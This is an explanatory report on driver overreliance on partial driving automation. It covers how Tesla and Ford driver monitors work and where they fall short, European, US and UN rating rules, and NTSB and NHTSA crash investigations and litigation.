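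Automation may well make driving less tiring, as most of the interviewed owners said of Autopilot. Other research that Nordhoff and colleagues review is divided. Hardman found that Autopilot users reported less strain, while Metz and colleagues found that fatigue increased during drives with automation. Tesla's data could also exaggerate the difference. Its drowsiness warning is based on "fatigued driving patterns", and a driver who is not steering shows fewer of them. The in-car message also encourages drowsy drivers to switch the system on. If they do, the event is recorded under manual driving, even if they are just as sleepy a minute later.

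Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not account for the time of day, which strongly affects fatigue. If owners use the system for the daytime commute and drive home manually late at night, manual driving will look more tiring than it is.

The third comparison measures whether drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the screen in the five seconds before the car crossed a lane line. It uses 28,307 lane changes by Tesla's European engineering vehicles:

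| Direction | Checked, driving by hand | Checked, supervising the system |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Tesla calls this strong evidence against overreliance. It is better evidence than the warning rate, because the camera recorded where people looked whether or not they got a warning. But the people recorded were Tesla's own test drivers. Tesla also reports consistent results from demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers, though anyone on a demonstration drive is likely to pay attention to the car.

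A glance at the screen is enough to pass the test, so a supervisor can also pass without having looked for a motorcycle in the next lane. People supervising the system have more reason to look at the screen, which could explain some of their advantage on the right. Counting only glances at mirrors and side windows would show whether it does.

### Drivers asleep on video

NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). NBC also reported on drivers who used laptops or watched videos at the wheel. Some said they had evaded the cabin camera by wearing sunglasses or covering the lens.

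Unless most of the videos are staged, they prove that people sometimes sleep while these systems drive, and that the monitoring does not always prevent it. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because most cases go unrecorded unless somebody alongside has a phone to film the driver, and the most startling clips spread widely. The number of videos can also grow because more people have the system. Tesla could estimate the rate much better by having trained reviewers examine a random sample of cabin recordings from consenting owners, including trips on which the car gave no warning.

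## How do cars check that the driver is watching, and does it work?

A driver monitoring system uses sensors on the steering wheel or in the cabin to estimate whether the driver is supervising the car, and issues a warning if the driver appears not to be. The system infers attention from a hand on the wheel or the direction of the eyes. No sensor measures attention directly, so a driver can hold the wheel and look at the road while thinking about something else.

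### What each sensor can tell

A torque sensor measures how hard the driver twists the steering wheel. Electric power steering already needs one, so using it to monitor the driver costs the maker very little. The sensor cannot detect a hand that rests on the rim without turning it, so the car warns some drivers even though they are holding the wheel. It also cannot distinguish a hand from anything else that applies force.

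A touch sensor detects a hand on the steering wheel through a change in electrical capacitance, even if the driver applies no force. This avoids many false warnings, but the sensor can't detect where the driver is looking, so someone can hold the wheel while reading a text message.

A cabin camera estimates which way the driver's head is pointing and, if it can see the pupils, where the eyes are looking. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), from Euro NCAP, Europe's new-car safety rating programme, has separate tests for turning the whole head (an "owl" movement) and moving mainly the eyes (a "lizard" movement). A system that tracks only the head will miss a lizard glance at the touchscreen.

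Gaze estimates are also imprecise. The NTSB gives a maximum error of 4.1 degrees for the Ford Mach-E's camera, or about 6.6 cm at the lower edge of the windscreen. That is accurate enough to distinguish a glance at the road from one at the touchscreen, but not from one at something just below the driver's view of the road. Very dark sunglasses can hide the eyes. Euro NCAP accepts this as long as the car alerts the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working.

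A camera aimed at the driver's face may miss what the hands are doing. IIHS had test drivers hold a phone-sized foam block while using hands-free systems. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that Ford's monitor did not detect that the driver's hands were full.

Even a perfect gaze tracker would miss some inattentive drivers. In the Volvo test-track experiments, several drivers hit an object they had been looking at. Drunk or tired drivers can also have their eyes pointing forward. The Mach-E's camera system detects only distraction. Ford's separate drowsiness feature detects drowsiness from variation in the driver's steering, so it cannot work while BlueCruise is steering.

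### From a glance to a stop

The NTSB describes how the 2022 Mach-E's camera system turns gaze into warnings while BlueCruise is on:

1. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the touchscreen, the instrument panel, a side window or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
2. When the gaze leaves the windscreen, a timer starts.
3. At five seconds, the car shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the car shows only the message and adds the chime three seconds later.
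4. If the driver keeps looking away, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
5. If the driver still does not look up, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines.

If the camera detects a gaze at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer normally returns to zero.

Some makers add a lockout for the rest of the trip, which makes ignoring the warnings costly.

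The choice of zones matters as much as the timer. A driver changing lanes has a good reason to look away from the windscreen and check a side window. Ford's five-second allowance is long enough for that check, but also for a text message. A maker that shortens the timer has to treat mirrors and side windows differently from the touchscreen, or the system will warn drivers for checking their surroundings.

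### How short glances reset the timer

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the touchscreen for four seconds, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for one second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning in that time.

Each glance at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the maximum US guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-car device. A driver following navigation directions can keep every glance within that limit and still see very little of the road.

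Euro NCAP counts a driver as distracted when glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The next table compares the two methods for a hypothetical driver who keeps repeating the San Antonio pattern.

| Time | Driver looks at | Ford's timer at the end | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.4 s | Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 1.4–1.8 s | Road | 0 | 1.4 s |
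| 1.8–3.4 s | Screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 3.4–3.8 s | Road | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 3.8–4.8 s | Screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 4.8–5.0 s | Road | 0 | 4.0 s |
| 5.0–10.0 s | Same pattern again | 0 | 8.0 s |
| 10.0–11.4 s | Screen | 1.4 s | 9.4 s |
| 11.4–11.8 s | Road | 0 | 9.4 s |
| 11.8–12.4 s | Screen | 0.6 s | 10.0 s: warning |

Ford's timer never exceeds 1.6 seconds, so the driver could look away 80% of the time for an hour without a warning. The accumulated measure triggers a warning after 12.4 seconds.

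A system that adds up glances away from the road also needs a rule for when to reset the count. The NTSB reports that under Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol, the driver had to look at the road for two seconds to reset it. The July 2026 version requires only that the driver look long enough to take in the situation. If a 0.2-second look were enough, adding up the glances would achieve nothing, because the count would return to zero every time the driver looked up.

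It is less clear that this measure would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver had already received two warnings for longer glances, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but the recorded glances account for only about 10 to 13 of those seconds. The glance that triggered the first warning lasted at least five seconds, and most of it fell before the 30-second period. He may also have looked away at other times.

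If he looked at the road for two seconds between the warnings, the count would have restarted, and an accumulated warning might have come too late or not at all. Any alarm may also fail to keep a driver watching. The second warning probably brought his eyes back to the road, since no stronger warning followed, but within seconds he was looking at the screen again.

### A phone that counted as the road

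The driver in the second Ford crash, in Philadelphia, appeared to be looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact. An image from the cabin camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone. In November 2024, NTSB investigators went to a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, to find out whether the monitor would detect someone looking at a phone in that position.

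The investigators used a stationary Mach-E of the same model year and connected a display that showed the driver monitor's decisions live. A stand-in driver copied the position in the crash image and looked at a series of markers, with and without a phone in his hands. He said "done" each time his eyes had settled, and they noted the zone the software reported.

| Driver looks at | Zone the monitor reported |
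|---|---|
| Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instrument panel |
| Just below the windscreen | Instrument panel, except that one reading with the phone held sideways alternated with windscreen |
| Phone, held upright or sideways | Windscreen |

The monitor measured the direction of his eyes fairly well but misidentified what he was looking at. A phone in the driver's line of sight to the road lies in almost the same direction as the road, and the camera cannot see objects between the wheel and the windscreen because it faces the driver from the steering column.

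This was a basic check with one driver, who was 3 inches taller than the woman in the crash, so it shows that she could have used a phone without a warning from the monitor, but not how often the mistake happens. More accurate gaze tracking alone would not fix the problem. The car would need to detect the phone, or detect that the driver's eyes were moving as if reading or focusing on something close.

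The NTSB has recommended that Ford change the driver monitors in its new vehicles so that they add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and warn drivers soon enough to keep glances short.

### The American ratings

IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. Its protocol is based on the principle that drivers should keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. Of 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

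None of the 14 systems met every requirement for detecting an inattentive driver. BMW's system detected when the driver's hands left the wheel but did not respond when the driver's face was hidden from its camera. The Mercedes system had no driver-facing camera.

The systems varied widely in how quickly they warned the driver. When a test driver looked away and held the foam block, Lexus Teammate gave audible and visual warnings after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven other systems did not combine two types of warning within the first 15 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels almost half a kilometre. Three never took emergency action, however long the driver ignored the warnings.

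Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the requirements for an emergency. The car has to start slowing within 35 seconds, contact emergency services or a help centre, and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

In IIHS ratings published nine days after the Philadelphia crash, Ford's systems met every requirement for attention reminders and came very close on monitoring, although the Mach-E was rated poor overall. In IIHS's published example of the reminder test, the driver keeps looking away, which a timer with a 0.2-second reset can handle well. Good marks on such a test are weak evidence of how the system handles a driver whose eyes keep moving between a screen and the road.

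The ratings also go out of date quickly. IIHS noted that some carmakers were already changing their systems through software updates, and that the Tesla software it tested predated a December 2023 recall.

### European ratings and UN rules

Euro NCAP has made driver monitoring a much larger part of its ratings. According to Auto Express, alerts for drowsiness and distraction were worth two points before 2026 and are now worth 25. Euro NCAP grades partial automation separately, and its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives no points for detecting the driver's hands if the car relies on steering torque alone.

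That grading also limits the credit a maker can get for skilful automation. Euro NCAP scores what the car can do and how well it keeps the driver engaged, each out of 100, and caps the first score at the level of the second, so a car with 90 points for assistance and 55 for engagement gets only 55 for assistance. The cap is suited to the problem described earlier, that drivers have less reason to watch when the system is more capable.

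Both programmes are voluntary, though carmakers want good scores. UN Regulation 171 is binding wherever authorities use it to approve Level 2 systems. Its original text, published on EUR-Lex, requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The next table compares how the car should respond under each of the three when a driver keeps looking away.

| | UN Regulation 171, original text | Euro NCAP, July 2026 | IIHS, March 2024 |
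|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | By 5 s | At 3 to 4 s | By 10 s |
| Stronger warning | By 8 s | More urgent if the driver falls asleep | By 20 s, unless the car is already slowing |
| Car begins to slow or stop | By 18 s | Within 5 s of the start of a distinct final warning | By 35 s |
| Lockout | After more than one automatic stop has begun | Bonus points for a lockout after three distractions in 30 minutes | After one emergency slowdown |

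At 70 mph, a car travels about 560 metres in the 18 seconds that the UN rule allows and more than a kilometre in the 35 seconds that IIHS allows. These limits suit a driver who has fallen ill or gone to sleep on a clear road, but they give no protection against a stopped vehicle a few seconds ahead.

Under Regulation 171, a 0.2-second look at the road can reset the timer, as it did in Ford's system, though a longer look may be necessary depending on the situation. Carmakers must also have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets. But the regulation sets no limit on the total time spent looking away, so the approval authority has to judge whether the strategy is good enough.

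Euro NCAP's rules are more precise but also have gaps. With the automation on, a maker may extend the three-second threshold to 4.5 seconds in easy conditions, as long as the car is stricter in demanding ones, such as when pedestrians are nearby. This should reduce needless warnings, but the car will be most lenient when it classifies the road as safe, and it may be wrong. The phone test covers phones held on the wheel or in front of the windscreen, but leaves out the central part of the driver's view, where looking at a phone is hardest to distinguish from looking at the road.

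The UN rules have changed quickly. Amendments that GlobalAutoRegs (2024) lists as adopted let some cars operate without asking the driver to hold the wheel. In June 2026 the UN committee adopted the rules on hands-free driving that its working party had endorsed in January, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The proposal for those rules also strengthens driver monitoring. Norway's representative welcomed this but thought the hands-free rules might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

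Distraction warnings are also becoming standard in cars without automation. The NTSB notes that the EU has required them in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports that UN members approved a similar regulation by 35 votes to none.

The United States has no performance rule for driver monitoring. After a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop standards with SAE International and then make them mandatory. SAE never responded to the NTSB's request. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that it had enough expertise to write standards alone, and it presented some initial research that November. In March 2026 the NTSB replaced its earlier requests and asked NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances and recognise when a driver is looking at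 a phone.

### Do earlier warnings help?

Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road in the Volvo experiments, but drivers in the month-long Autopilot study learned how long they could wait before responding.

An earlier warning leaves less time for such habits, but it often comes too late for the driver to avoid the immediate hazard. In the earlier example of a stopped car 150 metres ahead at 70 mph, Ford's five-second warning would come after the crash. A three-second warning would come with 56 metres left. The car would travel 47 of those metres before the driver reacted, and would still hit the stopped car at close to full speed. The main benefit of a three-second threshold would have to come from teaching drivers not to look away for so long.

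Euro NCAP therefore also rewards cars that use the monitor to prepare their other safety systems. Within a second of the driver looking away, the forward collision warning or emergency braking should become more sensitive and act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At 70 mph, a car travels about 6 metres in that time. The gain is small and depends on the car detecting the obstacle, but it does not require the driver to respond to an alarm.

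### Do hands-on systems need a camera?

BMW has questioned whether a driver-facing camera adds much when the system already requires hands on the wheel. This doubt has some merit, given the evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel react faster when the system fails without warning.

A wheel sensor cannot detect where the driver is looking. BMW's sensor detected hands reliably in the IIHS tests, but a driver holding the wheel can still be looking at a phone. A camera would catch many of these drivers, which is a strong reason to use both sensors, although no study here measures how many crashes the combination prevents.

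The NTSB likewise found Ford's use of both torque and gaze an improvement on torque alone. However, Ford monitors torque only in the hands-required mode, and both fatal crashes happened in hands-free mode, when the camera was the only check. As carmakers extend hands-free driving, more drivers will rely on a system that monitors them in only one way.

### Lockouts and shared steering

Lockouts fell during the Autopilot study, but one driver accounted for most of them, so the fall is only weak evidence that lockouts deter inattention. A lockout can also come too late to influence most people. The UN rule lets a car wait to lock the driver out until it has twice begun an automatic stop because the driver did not respond. Euro NCAP gives a bonus to cars that lock the driver out after three distractions in half an hour, a threshold that an ordinary inattentive driver is much more likely to reach.

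If the driver is tired, a lockout returns the steering to someone who may be falling asleep. The car needs to hand over control gently and advise a drowsy driver to stop and rest, as well as locking them out.

Shared steering gives the driver something to do instead of checking for signs of attention. The Delft experiment and the IIHS survey of owners both suggest that it keeps drivers more involved. The IIHS ratings require lane centring to stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction. Of the 14 systems rated, only Super Cruise and the two from Tesla did not meet this requirement.

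Euro NCAP tests how steering assistance responds when the driver steers, using a manoeuvre like avoiding a pothole at 72 km/h. A robot or driver moves the car slightly within its lane while instruments measure the force needed. For full marks, the wheel must not resist too strongly and the assistance must continue throughout. A car whose steering assistance stops during the manoeuvre can score at most 5 of the 25 points for collaboration.

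That failure also affects the car's main safety rating. A car that offers partial automation must get at least half the points for collaboration to earn any of the rating's 25 points for driver monitoring. A car with an excellent camera could therefore lose all 25 because its steering assistance switches off when the driver steers.

### Missing evidence from the road

Regulators have little evidence about how well these rules work in ordinary driving. When a UN working party discussed the latest amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from any delegation.

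The proposal for the June 2026 amendments requires carmakers to report safety-critical events and to submit other data at regular intervals. Those reports could show whether drivers had received warnings before a crash. They would be less useful for finding drivers whom the monitor wrongly classified as attentive, since the car's records would contain no warning. To find those drivers, reviewers would need to watch cabin video from ordinary trips without knowing how the monitor had classified them.

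## What have crash investigations found about overreliance?

After a serious crash, investigators can often recover the car's record of what it detected and what the driver did. The NTSB has published six investigations of Level 2 crashes, four involving Teslas and two involving Fords. In all six, the NTSB included a driver's overreliance on the automation in its statement of probable cause.

The NTSB looks for causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can press for a recall. Civil juries decide who must pay damages. These bodies can reach different conclusions about the same crash because each applies a different test.

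### Four Tesla crashes, 2016 to 2019

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck* (2017), the car was travelling at 74 mph, and nothing in its records indicated that it had identified the lorry. Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for crossing traffic.

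The driver had a clear view for about 345 metres, which gave him at most 10.4 seconds to see the lorry and respond. The lorry did not block his lane for all of that time, so he may have had less. He did not brake or steer. His last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes earlier.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the wheel sensor detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds. The sensor may have missed a resting hand, but the car also showed him seven visual warnings, and six of them progressed to a chime. Investigators never learned what he was doing instead of watching the road. They found no evidence that he was using his phone or a laptop, though crash damage made some checks inconclusive.

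The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the car let the driver use it on a road where other vehicles could cross.

The next three crashes involved different errors by the car:

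| Crash | What the car did | What investigators learned about the driver | Design weakness the NTSB named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Sped up when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, and hit a parked fire engine at 31 mph | Wheel sensor detected his hands for 51 seconds in almost 14 minutes | Autopilot permitted disengagement |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Steered out of its lane and hit the end of a barrier at 71 mph, killing the driver | Was playing a game on his phone | Ineffective monitoring of the driver |
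| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Did not respond to a crossing lorry at 69 mph, killing the driver | Wheel sensor did not detect his hands in the last eight seconds | Autopilot permitted disengagement and worked on unsuitable roads |

The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one in Williston. The NTSB again cited the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot. It also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, a limit the NTSB had recommended after Williston.

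The Delray Beach driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact, so a long, dull spell of monitoring cannot explain his inattention. It looks more like a habit, as in the study of Tesla owners who looked away from the road more often as soon as they engaged the system. The Mountain View driver had told his family that the car had previously steered towards the same barrier, yet he still did not keep watching the road there.

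Investigators established what had distracted the driver only in the Mountain View crash. In the other three cases, the NTSB inferred disengagement from the driver's lack of response to an obvious hazard. That inference is reasonable, but some of these drivers may have seen the hazard and expected the car to deal with it, as in the Volvo test-track experiments.

### San Antonio, February 2024

Investigators had better evidence about the drivers in the Ford crashes because the Mach-E has a cabin camera. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and the speed limit was 70 mph. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Honda's driver died.

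An attentive driver could have seen the Honda in time. The road was dry, straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, which the Ford took about 12 seconds to cover. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The driver of the Chevrolet that swerved around the Honda estimated being at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, so the NTSB concluded that the Chevrolet had not blocked the Ford driver's view of the Honda. But traffic was light, and drivers do not expect a stopped car on an open road at night.

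The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The NTSB concluded that his last looks at the road were too brief for him to recognise the danger. It cited a laboratory experiment in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

The cabin camera saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact, in which the driver's left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. However, according to the gaze data, he was looking at the screen at that moment, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

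The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction caused by overreliance. It also cited the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. The Honda's position may have been due to its driver's drinking. His blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment, but investigators could not determine why he had stopped.

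The gaze data are strong evidence that the driver was distracted, but they don't show overreliance on their own, since people also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars. The NTSB inferred overreliance from his glances, the two warnings he had already received and his familiarity with BlueCruise. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. The inference is persuasive because someone steering by hand who looked away for four seconds in every five would soon drift out of the lane.

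It is unclear whether the Ford detected the Honda and filtered it out or never detected it. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, and the NTSB could not establish why.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a disabled Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out, when a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, killing both men. The road was dry but dark, and the speed limit in the work zone was 45 mph.

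This time the module did store sensor data:

| Time before impact | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | 77 mph, BlueCruise available but not on, driver looking away from the road |
| 1 min 43 s | 78 mph, hands-required mode on |
| 1 min 26 s | 78 mph, hands-free mode on |
| 26 s | 71 mph, warning to look at the road |
| 23 s | Driver's eyes on the road |
| 2.0 s | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right |
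| 1.6 s to 0.6 s | No vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead |
| 0.2 s to impact | Request for a collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. For the next second, the Ford recorded an empty lane, although the Elantra was at most about 50 metres ahead. The camera never identified a threat, so the late detection probably came from radar alone. The Ford assigned this detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires 5.

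The Ford's driver, who was 23, had been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours later found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, then added the alcohol that her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour:

Lower estimate: 0.126 / 1.2 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14

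Upper estimate: 0.126 / 1.2 + 3.5 × 0.025 = 0.19

Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A laboratory also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of her state at the time of the crash.

She was probably also using a phone, which the driver monitor would have counted as looking at the road. Her speed also reduced the time she had to respond. The NTSB calculated that the road's shape allowed a view of at least 160 metres. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier stopped-car example, a driver needs about 120 metres to stop from 71 mph and 59 metres from 45 mph. A sober, watchful driver could therefore have stopped even at 71 mph, but only if the Elantra came into view at least 3.8 seconds ahead. At 45 mph, 2.9 seconds would have been enough. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra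 for part of the approach, and investigators could not determine when it changed lanes.

Ford's speed-limit function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, was probably off, because the car was going faster than the function allows. It lets drivers cruise at up to 20 mph above the limit, which would be 65 mph in this work zone. This assumes the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph.

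The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and because of distraction, likely from a phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It found that her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise also contributed. Newsday reported that prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date in March 2026.

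The Philadelphia crash is a weaker example of overreliance than the San Antonio crash. A driver with that much alcohol in her blood might have hit the Elantra even in a car without BlueCruise, and she was driving at 77 mph before she switched it on. Hands-free driving may have made it easier to hold a phone, but the records are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the alcohol.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

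The NTSB asked Ford to set speed tolerances that suit the road and the system's capabilities, in addition to the changes to driver monitoring and emergency braking described earlier. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum operating speeds and designs that keep drivers engaged.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require cars to record the state of the automation, its warnings and its faults. Investigators had needed Ford's help to determine that BlueCruise was on in these two crashes. The NTSB had made similar requests after Williston, and in 2026 it closed them, classifying the government's response as unacceptable.

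Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to the Texas broadcaster KVIA, and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings, but the NTSB listed the system's limits as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash and Ford's speed-control design as one in the Philadelphia crash. NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise separately, according to Carrier Management (2026).

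Better emergency braking would help even when the driver is not watching. From September 2029, a US rule requires most new cars travelling at up to 62 mph to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the car must brake automatically, but the rule does not specify how much it must slow. The NTSB estimated that a car that began braking from 74 mph at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In one study of rear-end crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. In the Philadelphia crash, the rule would have required a car travelling at the 45 mph limit to stop before hitting the Elantra.

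### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA's first investigation of Autopilot followed the Williston crash and found no defect in the car's crash avoidance systems. In track tests, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions but did not respond effectively to crossing vehicles, and neither did a Mercedes that NHTSA tested for comparison. According to the NTSB, no carmaker that NHTSA contacted had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic. NHTSA thus judged the technology against what it was designed to do, while the NTSB also asked whether the design let drivers misuse it.

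NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | 45% |
| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 | 31% |
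| The Tesla left the road after the driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 24% |

The first group best fits the pattern of overreliance. NHTSA identified 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. The last group looks more like mode confusion, in which the driver turns the wheel, the automatic steering switches off and the driver does not realise nobody is steering. A camera that keeps the driver's eyes on the road might not prevent this, but a clearer signal or cooperative steering could.

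In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. NHTSA had concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

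NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It was concerned about 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Even a good remedy would leave some crashes, so those 20 do not show that the update failed. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile before and after it, on similar roads.

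### Investigations of Full Self-Driving and openpilot

Two later NHTSA investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The agency opened the first in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. That investigation now covers 3.2 million cars and could lead to a recall. Poor visibility makes supervision hard because it can affect the driver and the cameras at the same time. The driver may have to notice a failure the car gives no warning of while struggling to see.

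NHTSA opened the second investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Teslas had run red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. It began with 58 reports and had about 80 by December 2025. Some drivers complained that the car did not indicate what it was about to do as it approached a red light. A driver in that position may have only a second or two to decide whether the car is braking late or not braking at all.

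In 2026 NHTSA also began a probe of openpilot, the open-source system that Yang and colleagues used to check lane icons. Owners add openpilot to cars that other companies built, so the carmaker does not control how openpilot monitors the driver. NHTSA's findings could therefore affect the division of responsibility between carmakers and suppliers of add-on systems.

### The Benavides verdict

US law bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages, so a jury has to reach its own view of a crash. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove through a T-junction near Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone. His foot was on the accelerator, which took the car above its set cruising speed and stopped the cruise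 control from braking.

Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The driver testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

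0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = about $243 million

Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the damages Tesla was ordered to pay, so the total is a poor guide to how the jury divided responsibility. Tesla said it would appeal. It first asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026.

The verdict does not bind other juries, but it shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible even when the driver was plainly negligent. The jury could find both that the driver should have been watching and that Tesla had encouraged him not to watch.

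### Katy, June 2026

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why investigators should not assume overreliance whenever a car has a self-driving feature. A federal probe suggested that Tesla's system was not to blame, because the driver had overridden it with the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator, even by mistake, takes over part of the driving from the system.

Pedal data alone cannot show what a driver believed the car would do. In Key Largo the driver was also pressing the accelerator, yet he testified that he still expected the car to stop. Investigators need to know both which pedal the driver pressed and what the driver expected. Mistaking the accelerator for the brake is a different error from speeding up while trusting the car to monitor the road, and the two call for different remedies.

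### Mechanisms and rates

Investigations are good at establishing how a crash happened. The San Antonio data show, in steps of a fifth of a second, how a driver could look away most of the time without triggering another warning. One well-documented case is enough to prove this can happen, and a carmaker can fix the weakness without knowing how common it is.

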